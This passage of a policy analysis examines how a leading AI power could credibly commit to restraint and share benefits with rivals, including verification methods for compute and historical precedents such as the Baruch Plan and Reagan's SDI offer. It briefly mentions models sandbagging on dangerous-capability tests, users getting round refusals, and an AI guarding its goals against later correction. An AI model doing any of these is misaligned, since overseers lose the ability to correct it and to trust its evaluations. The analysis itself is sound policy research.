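The leader could, for example, train its AI systems to refuse to help with an attack on another state's sovereignty, even if the president ordered it. American developers already write model specifications, which describe how their systems should behave, and these could include respect for sovereignty. Alternatively, the leader could build systems without the most dangerous abilities, such as designing new superweapons. Special hardware might one day enforce such limits, but its proponents expect it to take several years to develop.

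Developers can't yet make AI reliably refuse prohibited requests. Users keep finding ways around a model's restrictions, and anyone with the weights can cheaply train the refusals away. The rival would therefore have to check the model and make sure nobody altered it afterwards. It would also have to know that the leader had no secret systems without the same restrictions.

A model that obeyed its restrictions might still help the leader dominate others indirectly. Advances in materials or energy could lead to better weapons, which people could use without the AI's help. To prevent this, the developer would have to restrict much useful research, and might lose many of the benefits the leader had promised to share.

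The guarantee would also have to survive an intelligence recursion. Every generation of AI would have to refuse to build a successor that lacked the same restrictions. Patell and Guest warn that this could increase the risk of an accident, because developers need to be able to correct an AI's mistaken goals. An AI that protects its commitment to sovereignty from all later changes might also protect a dangerous mistake. Somebody could also use the technique to fix malicious principles in place. These risks are a serious objection to using it in an agreement meant to lower the risk of losing control.

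A weaker version may still be worthwhile. Writing sovereignty into a public specification would create a visible rule that a government could remove only by overcoming some procedural obstacles. This would constrain the government slightly but wouldn't guarantee anything.

### Defensive weapons and automatic penalties

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed *active shields* in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. These are weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use in an attack. One kind would fire only after detecting aggression by the other side. A simpler kind would work only in certain areas, like a missile that disabled itself on entering the rival's airspace. States already put locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised launches, though the locks constrain individual officers rather than the whole military.

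The rival would have to be sure that the limits were real and that the leader could not remove them. Active shields would also need to make up a large part of the leader's arsenal, because otherwise the leader could attack with its ordinary weapons. The leader could also secretly build replacements without the limits.

The leader might also fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and the rival might hide a real attack to keep them locked. Each government would have a reason to propose triggers that it secretly knew how to fool. A geographical limit is easier to agree on, because a weapon only has to detect its own location. But such a limit would do little against cyberattacks, which could be a large part of what the rival fears.

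*Automatic degradation* would penalise the leader without anyone having to decide to do so. If sensors detected a first strike by the leader, a switch might cut the power to its military data centres or lock some of its weapons for a fixed period. This could solve a problem with deposits, which is that a third party might be too afraid to act. The return of UN sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal was designed to work similarly.

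The main danger is a false alarm. A rival that could forge evidence of an American attack could disable American defences just before attacking. The more severe the penalty, the more certain the leader would want to be that nobody could fake the trigger. An emergency override would help with false alarms but would also let an aggressive leader avoid the penalty. The leader could also build new systems outside the arrangement, although that would take time and money.

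Patell and Guest call all these ideas speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today. Placing chips abroad needs the fewest technical breakthroughs of these ideas, and the obstacles are mostly political. Guarantees built into AI or weapons would protect the rival better if they worked, but neither side could be confident that they would.

### When to hand over the benefits

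In one respect, a promise to share money is easier to keep than a promise of restraint. A leader that breaks it saves only the money, and in the earlier example giving away a tenth of its income reduced its welfare very little. The prospect of a modest loss of trade or reputation might be enough to keep it paying. But a leader that went on to dominate the rival could take back whatever it had given. The promise to share is therefore worth much less to a rival that doesn't believe the promise of restraint.

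If the leader paid in advance, the rival would not have to trust its promises, but, as in Powell's model, the leader would have too little to give before its power grew. Early payment also gives the rival no reason to hold off attacking, because the rival keeps the money either way.

It would be better to pay in stages, so the leader could make a payment every few months for as long as nobody attacked the project. The rival would then lose future payments by attacking, and the leader would have a reason to keep paying while an attack could still hurt it. Mueller similarly thinks that rewards in general work best when they are continuous, depend on good behaviour, and come with terms that leave little incentive to cheat.

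This arrangement is weakest near the end. Once the leader is safe from attack, it no longer needs to pay. If the rival foresees this, it will expect no further reward just when it has its last chance to stop the project. Quek notes that a state may not pay every instalment, and that it may need to bind itself to paying them for its promise to be believed. A deposit that covered the later payments would help, but it would have to be very large.

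Irrevocable transfers can protect the rival after that point. Suppose the leader gives the rival chips and defensive technology that halve what it would lose from attempted domination, so that V_B falls from 100 to 50. The rival could then accept up to a 40% chance that the leader changes its mind, rather than 20%. Cash would have the same effect only if the rival could turn it into protection quickly enough.

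The leader would also take a risk by handing over technology, because it could not get the technology back if the rival broke the agreement. The leader would probably want to deliver it as late as possible, while the rival would need it before the leader became dominant. The two governments would have to agree on a date acceptable to both, and a fast intelligence recursion might leave them very little time.

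The leader and its rival could also begin with small steps that each can reverse. China might halt its most advanced AI work, without dismantling its data centres, in exchange for access to American models. China could restart its work if the United States cheated, and the United States could cut off access if China did. This would limit the damage from an early betrayal and give officials practice in working together.

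But a record of keeping small promises is poor evidence that the leader will keep the largest one. Even an aggressive leader would keep the small ones, because cheating early would gain it little and would alert the rival. The steps also become harder to reverse as AI development speeds up. If the leader were advancing at ten times the old pace, a rival that paused for six months would miss as much progress as five years used to bring. Its right to restart would be worth much less than when it signed the agreement.

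### How much trust an uncertain rival needs

The rival in the discussion so far is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think this is the hardest case, and that credible restraint might then require both a large policy effort and technical breakthroughs. A real government would probably have some of the doubts mentioned earlier, about whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain it, and whether the United States would use it against others.

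A rival can estimate its risk of domination by multiplying these three chances. Suppose it puts them at 60%, 80% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones come true. The risk is then 24%, just above the 20% limit in the example. If modest measures persuaded the rival to lower the last figure to 40%, the risk would fall to about 19% and it would wait. A rival that put the first two chances at 100% would wait only if the leader could lower the last one to 20%.

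The promise may not have to last forever. If the rival expects to catch up in ten years, or to find some other source of strength, it needs to trust the leader only until then. This makes deposits with a fixed return date more useful, since they might cover most of the dangerous period.

China may have some of these doubts. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence services to follow American AI development closely, but notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical of today's large language models than their American counterparts. These doubts could disappear quickly if the technology improved. A leader that had relied on them would then need to offer much stronger guarantees, and might be less willing to do so.

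Some attempts at reassurance could themselves remove those doubts. Patell and Guest propose more congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, but warn that new rules might suggest that dangerous weapons are on the way. Mueller advises a leading government not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military. He concedes that such a government has limited influence over what people believe, because AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims to investors.

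Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." They think an American promise to use the technology peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately.

Even if Russia never fully believed the United States, in the game it would not attack if it thought the chance of domination was low enough. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is stronger if the rival already expects the leader to gain overwhelming power, or if it can attack reliably and with little loss to itself. With V_B at 100, an attack that was certain to succeed and lowered the rival's payoff by only 2 would be worthwhile whenever the rival saw more than a 2% chance of domination, and it is hard to imagine any American promise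 lowering Russia's estimate that far. Hendrycks and Khoja expect wary states to refuse even a voluntary halt in AI development unless they can detect violations and stop them.

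## How could each side check that the other complies?

Penalties can't deter cheating that nobody notices, so an agreement needs *verification*, a way for each party to check that the other is complying. The two states would want to check, from easiest to hardest, that the promised benefits have arrived, that the declared project follows the agreed procedures, that its risk is as low as the leader says, and that nobody is running a secret project.

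### Have the benefits arrived?

A government can confirm a cash payment from its own bank balance. If the agreement promised a share of profits, the government would also need to see the company's accounts. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) find in *Verification for International AI Governance* that transferring money is far simpler to verify than transferring trained models.

Chips fall in between, because the recipient can count them but cannot easily tell whether the sender has tampered with them. Nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The United States once considered giving Pakistan technology to help secure its nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials worried that the technology would also let the Americans disable the weapons, and no method available at the time could show whether they were right.

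The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two promises about AI access. If the leader promises access to a particular model, the rival has to check that the answers it receives come from that model. If the leader promises access to its best model, the rival also has to check that the leader has nothing better in-house, which requires knowing about every model the leader has trained. A promise of access to a model that reaches a given score on a test the rival runs would be much easier to check.

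The leader would want to know that the chips it shared stayed where they were supposed to. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses video inspections of data centres and short-notice requests to send back particular chips. If a recipient had secretly passed on 5% of its chips, a request for 100 chosen at random would have a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip. These checks would show where the chips were but not what the recipient used them for. Harack and colleagues therefore rate chip-sharing as verifiable today only if the sender can tolerate some risk of misuse.

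### Is the declared project following the rules?

Under the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, a project would declare its large data centres and what it ran on them. Inspectors would check that the declarations were true and complete. The paper covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, and describes six methods that could each provide separate evidence.

| Method | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
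|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to inspectors in confidence | Usable soon | A few loyal insiders may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable soon | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | In use already | Agencies cannot easily show their evidence to others |
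| Physical sensors | Inspectors compare power use with the declared work and rerun samples of it | Needs development | Measurements are imprecise |
| Network taps | Devices record a sample of the data passing between chips | Needs development | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Features built into chips | Each chip signs a record of the work it has done | Early versions exist | Hackers have often broken similar features |

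Methods that rely on people are the most ready to use, because they need no new technology and large projects employ many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. But an intelligence recursion would automate much of their work, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers as the danger grew. The staff who build and maintain the data centres would remain, though they might not know what the computers were doing.

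Chips that report on their own work would give the most detail, but they have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. If inspectors found an unfixable flaw in 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

One alternative is to put the monitoring hardware beside the AI chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a separate processor inside a tamper-proof case that monitors everything going in and out of the chip. It could count the operations in a training run or block work that broke the rules. This hardware does not exist yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifies chip-level metering as still needing research, and cites an estimate that it would take 18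 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. By that estimate, if developers started now, it would become widespread between about 2032 and 2034.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about devices installed elsewhere in a data centre, such as in its networking equipment. These do not need the most advanced manufacturing, and a focused effort might produce and install them in as little as several months. They could form part of a system that tests a model without revealing it:

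1. While the project trains its model, the monitoring devices produce *cryptographic commitments*, short codes that fix the data without disclosing it.
2. The project sends the encrypted model, code and data to a neutral data centre that both states have inspected.
3. The rival sends tests, which it keeps secret so that the project cannot prepare for them.
4. The neutral computers confirm that the data match the commitments, run the tests and release only the result, which could be a single "pass" or "fail".

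An AI system could act as the inspector in the last step. A fixed test only finds what its designers thought of, while a human inspector can follow up on something odd but will remember any secrets. An AI inspector could investigate freely, and the two states could then wipe its memory. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought it was unclear when AI would be reliable enough to do this. AI agents have since become much more capable, but the rival might still not trust an AI inspector, because the strongest models come from the companies the rival would want to inspect.

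Some other parts of the system are also unfinished. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) reports that methods for proving which data trained a model need more research before anyone can use them. Sensors also have a margin of error. If inspectors could measure the work done by a million chips only to within 5%, the project could hide the work of up to 50,000 chips.

Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. The effort so far has been small. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in 2024 grants for flexible hardware guarantees, and up to $10 million more expected in 2025 for hardware mechanisms in general. Ansari found in April 2026 that the mechanisms a treaty would need most were the least mature.

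### Is the risk as low as the leader claims?

Even a perfect version of this system would prove only that the project had run a test and passed it, not that the model had less than a 1% chance of escaping control. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate unsolved problem, because existing tests measure risk poorly and a rule such as a limit on training operations may not capture the risks people worry about. A model might also *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

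Verification could still narrow the disagreement. The rival could run its own tests on the leader's model without getting a copy of it. The rival's inspectors could also ask the project's safety researchers in private whether they agreed with the official risk estimate. If the leader had declared a 1% risk and most of the researchers thought it was 10%, that would be important for the rival to know, even though neither number would be a measurement.

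### Is there a secret project?

Visiting the data centres a state discloses cannot prove that it has no others. Inspectors can reduce this problem by counting chips, because the world has a limited number of them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think someone could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

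New chips are easier to follow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the memory that AI chips need. If inspectors tracked every chip from the factory, they would only have to search for the ones that already existed when the agreement began. Ansari warns that this opportunity is shrinking as chip-making becomes less concentrated.

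Satellites can identify large data centres by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program that classified buildings found every data centre above that size but missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

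These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could disguise a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They note that their detection threshold rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

A site with 10,000 chips could break a strict agreement within days. The treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would allow at most 10²⁴ operations for one training run. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak, the site would reach that limit in three days.

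Such a site would be far too small to overtake a leading project running at full speed, since the largest developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. But the agreement is meant to slow the leading project. If progress is proportional to computing power and the declared project runs at a tenth of its full speed, a secret project with a tenth of its computing power could keep up. Inspectors must therefore be able to find smaller secret projects as the limit on risk gets stricter.

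A cheating state could also split its training among several small sites. To be cautious, Harack and colleagues assume this would work with little loss of efficiency. The best chance of catching it may be through the builders, electricians and engineers each site needs. Satellites might miss an underwater data centre, but the state would probably have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one.

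### When inspection helps an attacker

More intrusive inspections would make cheating easier to detect, but governments often refuse them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is a conflict between transparency and security. An agreement has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side would do better by attacking it.

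Their model shows how much transparency an agreement needs. Let λ be the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period and τ the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Let S be the most that the cheater would lose if the agreement ended, G what it would gain from success, and k the cost of trying. If both states care enough about the future, cheating does not pay when

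[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. If cheating has a 10% chance of success in each period, inspectors need at least a 33% chance of detecting it. If faster AI progress raises the chance of success to 20%, they need at least an 88% chance. So a slower project, besides being safer, can be checked with less intrusive inspection.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured Washington, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without them. The most successful agreements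 covered large warships, which spies could count from outside. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself.

Outsiders can see a large data centre but not what it is computing, so checking a limit on risk would require inspectors inside. If the rival is considering sabotage, those inspectors could learn which cooling system is vulnerable, where the backup power is and which employees might take a bribe. Even a monitoring device could give hackers a way in.

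The earlier model of the rival's choice shows how inspections could backfire. A rival whose attack would work only half the time attacks only if waiting is worth less than −40. Suppose the rival learns enough from inspections to make an attack certain to work, which raises that threshold to −20. If inspections also confirm that the leader is sharing benefits and has cut the accident risk to 1%, waiting is worth −12.9 and the rival still waits. But if they show that the leader is sharing benefits while running a 10% risk, waiting is worth −20.8 and the rival attacks. Without inspections, it would have waited in both cases.

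This danger is smaller if the inspectors learn little new. The locations of many large American data centres are already public, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be mildest at civilian sites in countries with a free press, and most severe where the military runs the site and the government conceals a great deal. By that reasoning, a commercial American project would be easier to inspect than a secret government one, and American inspectors would have more trouble getting into Chinese sites than Chinese inspectors would have getting into American ones.

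Technology can also limit what inspectors learn. Devices would be harder to use for spying if they had no internet connection and a simple design that both sides had examined. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. That is plausible for code and model weights, which can stay encrypted, but a building's layout is harder to hide from inspectors who have to check that its monitoring equipment is intact. Harack and colleagues suggest putting military chips in closely monitored containers that can move to undisclosed places. This would protect the chips from attack, but it would not reassure a rival that wanted to be able to destroy them.

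### What states could check today

An agreement signed now would have to rely on methods that already work.

| Part of the agreement | Could states check it now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Yes | Access to company accounts, if the sum depends on profits |
| Delivery of chips | Mostly | A way to rule out hidden flaws |
| Access to the leader's best model | No | Knowledge of every model the leader has |
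| A full shutdown of a declared data centre | Yes, with inspectors on site | Little |
| Procedures inside a running project | Partly, through staff and intelligence | Tested monitoring devices and a neutral data centre |
| A limit on what models can do | Partly, if the project cooperates | Proof that the model did its best and that no stronger one exists |
| A maximum probability of losing control | No | A way to measure it |
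| No secret site with more than 100,000 H100s | Probably | Better tracing of existing chips |
| No secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s | Not if the owner is hiding it | Better detection and chip tracking |

A shutdown is easier to check than a rule about how the project operates, because idle chips draw little power and inspectors can watch the switches. The rival could therefore verify a 60-day pause like the one discussed earlier, if inspectors also watched the leader's other large data centres in case it moved the work there.

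But a full shutdown would also cut off the customers whose payments might fund the shared benefits. The leader would prefer to stop training and keep serving customers, and inspectors would then have to distinguish one from the other. Ansari cites software that identifies AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. The operators in those tests were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to disguise its work.

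## What happened when a leading state offered to share a decisive technology?

The United States has several times offered to share a technology that it thought might decide future wars. During the Second World War it promised to keep sharing its atomic work with Britain, but Britain received far less than it expected. In 1946 it proposed to hand atomic energy over to an international authority, and in 1986 President Reagan offered to share missile defences with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union accepted neither offer.

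### International ownership of atomic energy

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, but many of its scientists expected the Soviet Union to build one within a few years. Secretary of State James Byrnes asked his deputy Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, to study how countries could control the technology together. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and a few other consultants did most of the work. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode's lessons for governing AI, calls the result the most detailed American proposal of the period.

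Oppenheimer's group thought inspectors alone could not stop a determined government from cheating. They proposed a United Nations Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium from the mine onwards and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still operate power stations, using fuel from the authority. Cheating would be easier to recognise, because any government caught mining uranium for itself would already be breaking the rules.

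The group also planned for the possibility that the arrangement would collapse. The authority would spread its reactors and factories among several countries, so that if each government seized the ones in its territory, no country would gain a large advantage. Forethought's proposal to put half of an AI project's data centres outside the United States would offer similar protection.

The plan had serious weaknesses. It relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel, or mixing in another isotope so that the fuel would work in a power station but not in a bomb. Other scientists criticised this almost immediately, and it turned out not to work. The plan also left open whether the authority would destroy America's existing bombs or keep them. The United States would hand over information first, then its plants, and finally its bombs, but the plan set no date for it to stop making new ones.

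### Who would disarm first

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, so he changed it. He left more of the mining to private companies and demanded swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted to stop permanent members of the UN Security Council from vetoing action on atomic matters. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once an adequate system of control was working.

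The Soviet Union would have had to begin by allowing a survey of its uranium and other atomic resources. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what it wanted and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same objection at the time. He wrote that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking them to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

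Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would sign a ban on atomic weapons, then destroy all their bombs within three months. Each government would punish its own violators, and the Security Council veto would still apply. The United States would therefore have given up its bombs before anyone could reliably check that the Soviet Union was not building some. Each side's plan required the other to take the greater risk first.

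Baruch concentrated on the Security Council veto, which would only have protected a treaty violator from official punishment. Acheson and others argued that it hardly mattered, because the other countries could go to war with a violator whatever the Council decided. But Baruch had told Americans that the issue was essential, which made it difficult for him to compromise. The veto would not have let the Soviet Union stop the United States from building its next bomb, whereas a veto over training runs might let a rival stop the next AI system.

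### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a rejection. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side had changed its position in the six months since Baruch's speech.

Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building his own bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Inspections could have revealed targets to American bombers, an example of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. A Soviet physicist who advised Gromyko's delegation predicted that any international authority would in reality be American. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch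 Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin followed the negotiations closely but didn't necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable.

Many American officials were not eager for an agreement either, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The American officials wanted the bomb to offset the large Soviet army in Europe, and they expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets had too little good uranium and too weak an industry to catch up quickly, but they tested a bomb in August 1949.

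More openness would also have exposed American weakness. In January 1946, one group of military planners assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. The leader in an AI race might likewise resist inspections because they would show that its lead was smaller than others believed.

A fairer order of steps would have removed a reasonable Soviet objection, but it probably would not have produced an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as rough equality in both atomic and conventional forces, or a more accommodating Soviet leader. They caution that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

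The episode is weak evidence about whether sharing prevents attacks, because the Soviet Union had no practical way to destroy American atomic plants. It relied on spies and built its own plants. The calls for a preventive attack came from the leading side. In 1949 the American military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed giving the Soviets an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have their atomic facilities bombed. Truman never adopted this policy, but the proposal shows how a leading state could turn an offer to share into a threat. It also fits the RAND study's warning that the leading state may be the one that attacks.

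### America's promise to Britain

Britain was the first country to start a serious atomic bomb programme, but the war left it short of resources. It paused the programme and sent its experts to join the Manhattan Project as junior partners. Britain and the United States set the terms in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else unless both agreed.

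The United States and Britain would fully share scientific research, but would exchange information about large plants only where this helped to finish the bomb quickly. After the war, the American president would decide what commercial benefits Britain could have, and Prime Minister Winston Churchill gave up any claim beyond what the president considered fair. This left Britain with the weakest guarantee for the part of the project it would need most in peacetime.

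In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill went further, agreeing in a short note signed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it. They also rejected telling the world about the project to prepare for international control. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged both men to inform the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready, and they ordered an inquiry into his activities.

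Roosevelt died the following April. American officials could not find an authenticated copy of the note, so Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for a photocopy. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Truman knew nothing of the wartime promise of cooperation when he took office and ignored it when he found out. Many British ministers had not known about it either. Herbert Morrison told Parliament that Churchill's War Cabinet, in which he had served, never learned of the 1943 agreement (Hansard 1954).

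In November 1945 Truman signed a new statement with Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, and the Canadian prime minister. It called for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Attlee expected American help with the large reactors Britain had decided to build to make plutonium. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. A later State Department memorandum by Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes the dispute.

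American officials had other reasons for withholding atomic energy from their ally. They worried about putting plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack. They also thought they would have to register a new agreement with the United Nations, which might embarrass them during the talks on international control, when America was offering to share atomic energy with the whole world.

Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often called the McMahon Act, which barred officials from giving most atomic information to any foreign country. Few of the legislators who voted for it knew about the wartime promises. Negotiations had already broken down that spring, and the law made it much harder for Truman or a later president to keep those promises.

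Britain still had strong leverage because of its uranium. Since July 1946 the two countries had divided new ore equally, and Britain was building up far more than it could use while the United States was running short. In November 1947 the Americans reopened negotiations, partly to get the surplus. The agreement of January 1948 gave them most of the ore. It also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its right to a say over use of the bomb. In return, Britain received information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson concedes that the United States shared less in practice than the British wanted.

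Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. In 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb, Congress amended the law and the two countries resumed close cooperation on weapons. Britain had more success when it could offer uranium or expertise than when it relied on the wartime promises.

This is discouraging for a rival that would have to rely on an American promise, since Britain was a close ally and had helped to build the bomb. The United States needed British help less once the bomb worked (the power shift problem), and Truman and Congress did not feel bound by what Roosevelt had promised (the type shift problem). Secrecy made matters worse, since a public treaty approved by the Senate would have been harder to ignore. But the United States did not use its monopoly to conquer or threaten Britain, so a state that breaks a promise to share may still keep a promise of restraint.

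### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to develop defences, some of them in space, against nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could strike first and then use these defences to stop their weakened retaliation. Reagan hoped that sharing the defences would ease this fear.

His officials had trouble working out how to do it. In December 1985 his science adviser, George Keyworth, suggested that the two countries jointly control the defences based in space. In *Interagency Study on Sharing Strategic Defense Benefits with the Soviets*, Poindexter told Reagan that an interagency group had studied the idea and used it to develop criteria for judging other proposals. *Memorandum for the Record* (Weinberger, 1986), written when Weinberger was defence secretary, describes making the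 system available once it was shown to work, with deployment depending on the verified elimination of nuclear weapons. National Security Council talking points from the same period still list finding a way to share the benefits as a task, along with avoiding commitments that would limit America's options for SDI.

Reagan made the offer to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at their summit in Reykjavik on 11 October 1986. He proposed signing a treaty immediately that would commit the United States to sharing the benefits of missile defence as both countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. The American record, *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), shows that he cited the offer of 1946 as evidence of good faith. He said that the United States had once been able to dictate to the whole world and had chosen not to, and Gorbachev then moved on to his next question.

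Later in the meeting Gorbachev said he could not take the promise seriously, because the United States would not let the Soviet Union have oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories. If the country gave away its most advanced technology, he said, that would be "a second American Revolution", and it would not happen. Reagan answered that he would abandon the project himself if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

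The next morning Reagan gave a better argument. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session, he said the United States would share out of self-interest, because a technology that everyone had would threaten nobody. That made the promise more credible, but his successors would have had to keep it, since the schedule under discussion would have allowed deployment only after 1996, following three more presidential elections.

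The two men came close to a much larger agreement. They were ready to halve their long-range nuclear weapons in five years and eliminate all their ballistic missiles in ten, and at one point they talked about abolishing nuclear weapons altogether. During those ten years, neither country would withdraw from the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the final session shows that they could not agree on where the United States might test SDI in the meantime. Gorbachev insisted that testing be confined to laboratories. Reagan refused, because he had promised the public that he would not give up the programme, and asked Gorbachev to concede the point as a personal favour. Gorbachev replied that Moscow would think him a fool if he let the United States develop a shield while both sides were disarming.

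The summit therefore failed over testing, and the offer to share did little to help. If Gorbachev had believed that he would get the technology too, he might have worried less about where the Americans tested it. But he may not have feared the shield that much to begin with. He told Reagan that SDI was not a military concern at present, and his scientists had already advised him that the Soviet Union could counter it cheaply.

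Savranskaya and Blanton (2006), in *The Reykjavik File*, a collection of American and Soviet records, ask what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted Reagan's offer to share the technology. They think this would have put pressure on the United States to deliver, despite strong opposition from its military and foreign-policy establishment. Accepting might have been a good way to test Reagan's promise, but the Soviet Union would have dismantled its missiles before it learned the result. According to the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov, the American offer as a whole demanded "an exceptional level of trust".

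By the end of October Gorbachev was ready to allow tests in the air and on the ground, though not in space. But American officials were already retreating from what Reagan had discussed, and the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken him. The United States never built the shield he had described.

### Comparing the three offers

| | Quebec Agreement and Hyde Park note | Baruch Plan | Missile defence |
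|---|---|---|---|
| How secure was the lead? | Nobody had a bomb yet | The United States had the only bombs and expected to stay ahead for years | The United States led in research but had no working shield |
| Who had to move first? | Britain, by sending its experts | The Soviet Union, by revealing its resources | Both, by cutting missiles, but the United States would share only later |
| Did the leader already share lesser things? | Yes, a great deal | Little, and it had just ended wartime aid | Little, and it restricted exports of ordinary machinery |
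| What happened? | The United States stopped most sharing after the war | No agreement | No agreement |

Making an offer early did not guarantee that it would be honored in full. Roosevelt made his promises before anyone had a bomb, while British help was still valuable, but Truman was less generous once the bomb existed. Baruch made his offer after the United States had taken the lead, when many officials saw little need for a bargain. Reagan offered technology that might never work, so his promise was easy to make and its value was hard to judge.

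In all three cases the weaker side would have given up something valuable before it received the most important benefits. Smaller exchanges in which both sides gave something at every step would be fairer, but the two governments would have to agree on what each contribution was worth. In 1946 that would have meant comparing a map of Soviet uranium deposits with information about American reactors, when neither side knew how much the other's secret would help it.

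Gorbachev's complaint about milk factories applies most directly to AI. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why a country that withholds today's advanced chips would share superintelligence. The United States could make a future offer more believable by sharing less dangerous things first, but Britain's experience shows that even extensive cooperation does not guarantee access to the leader's most valuable technology.

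Leading states have shared technology in other cases. The United States let its allies into Intelsat, and it shared civilian nuclear technology through the Atoms for Peace programme and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These promises were easier to keep because they did not require the United States to give up its military lead.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

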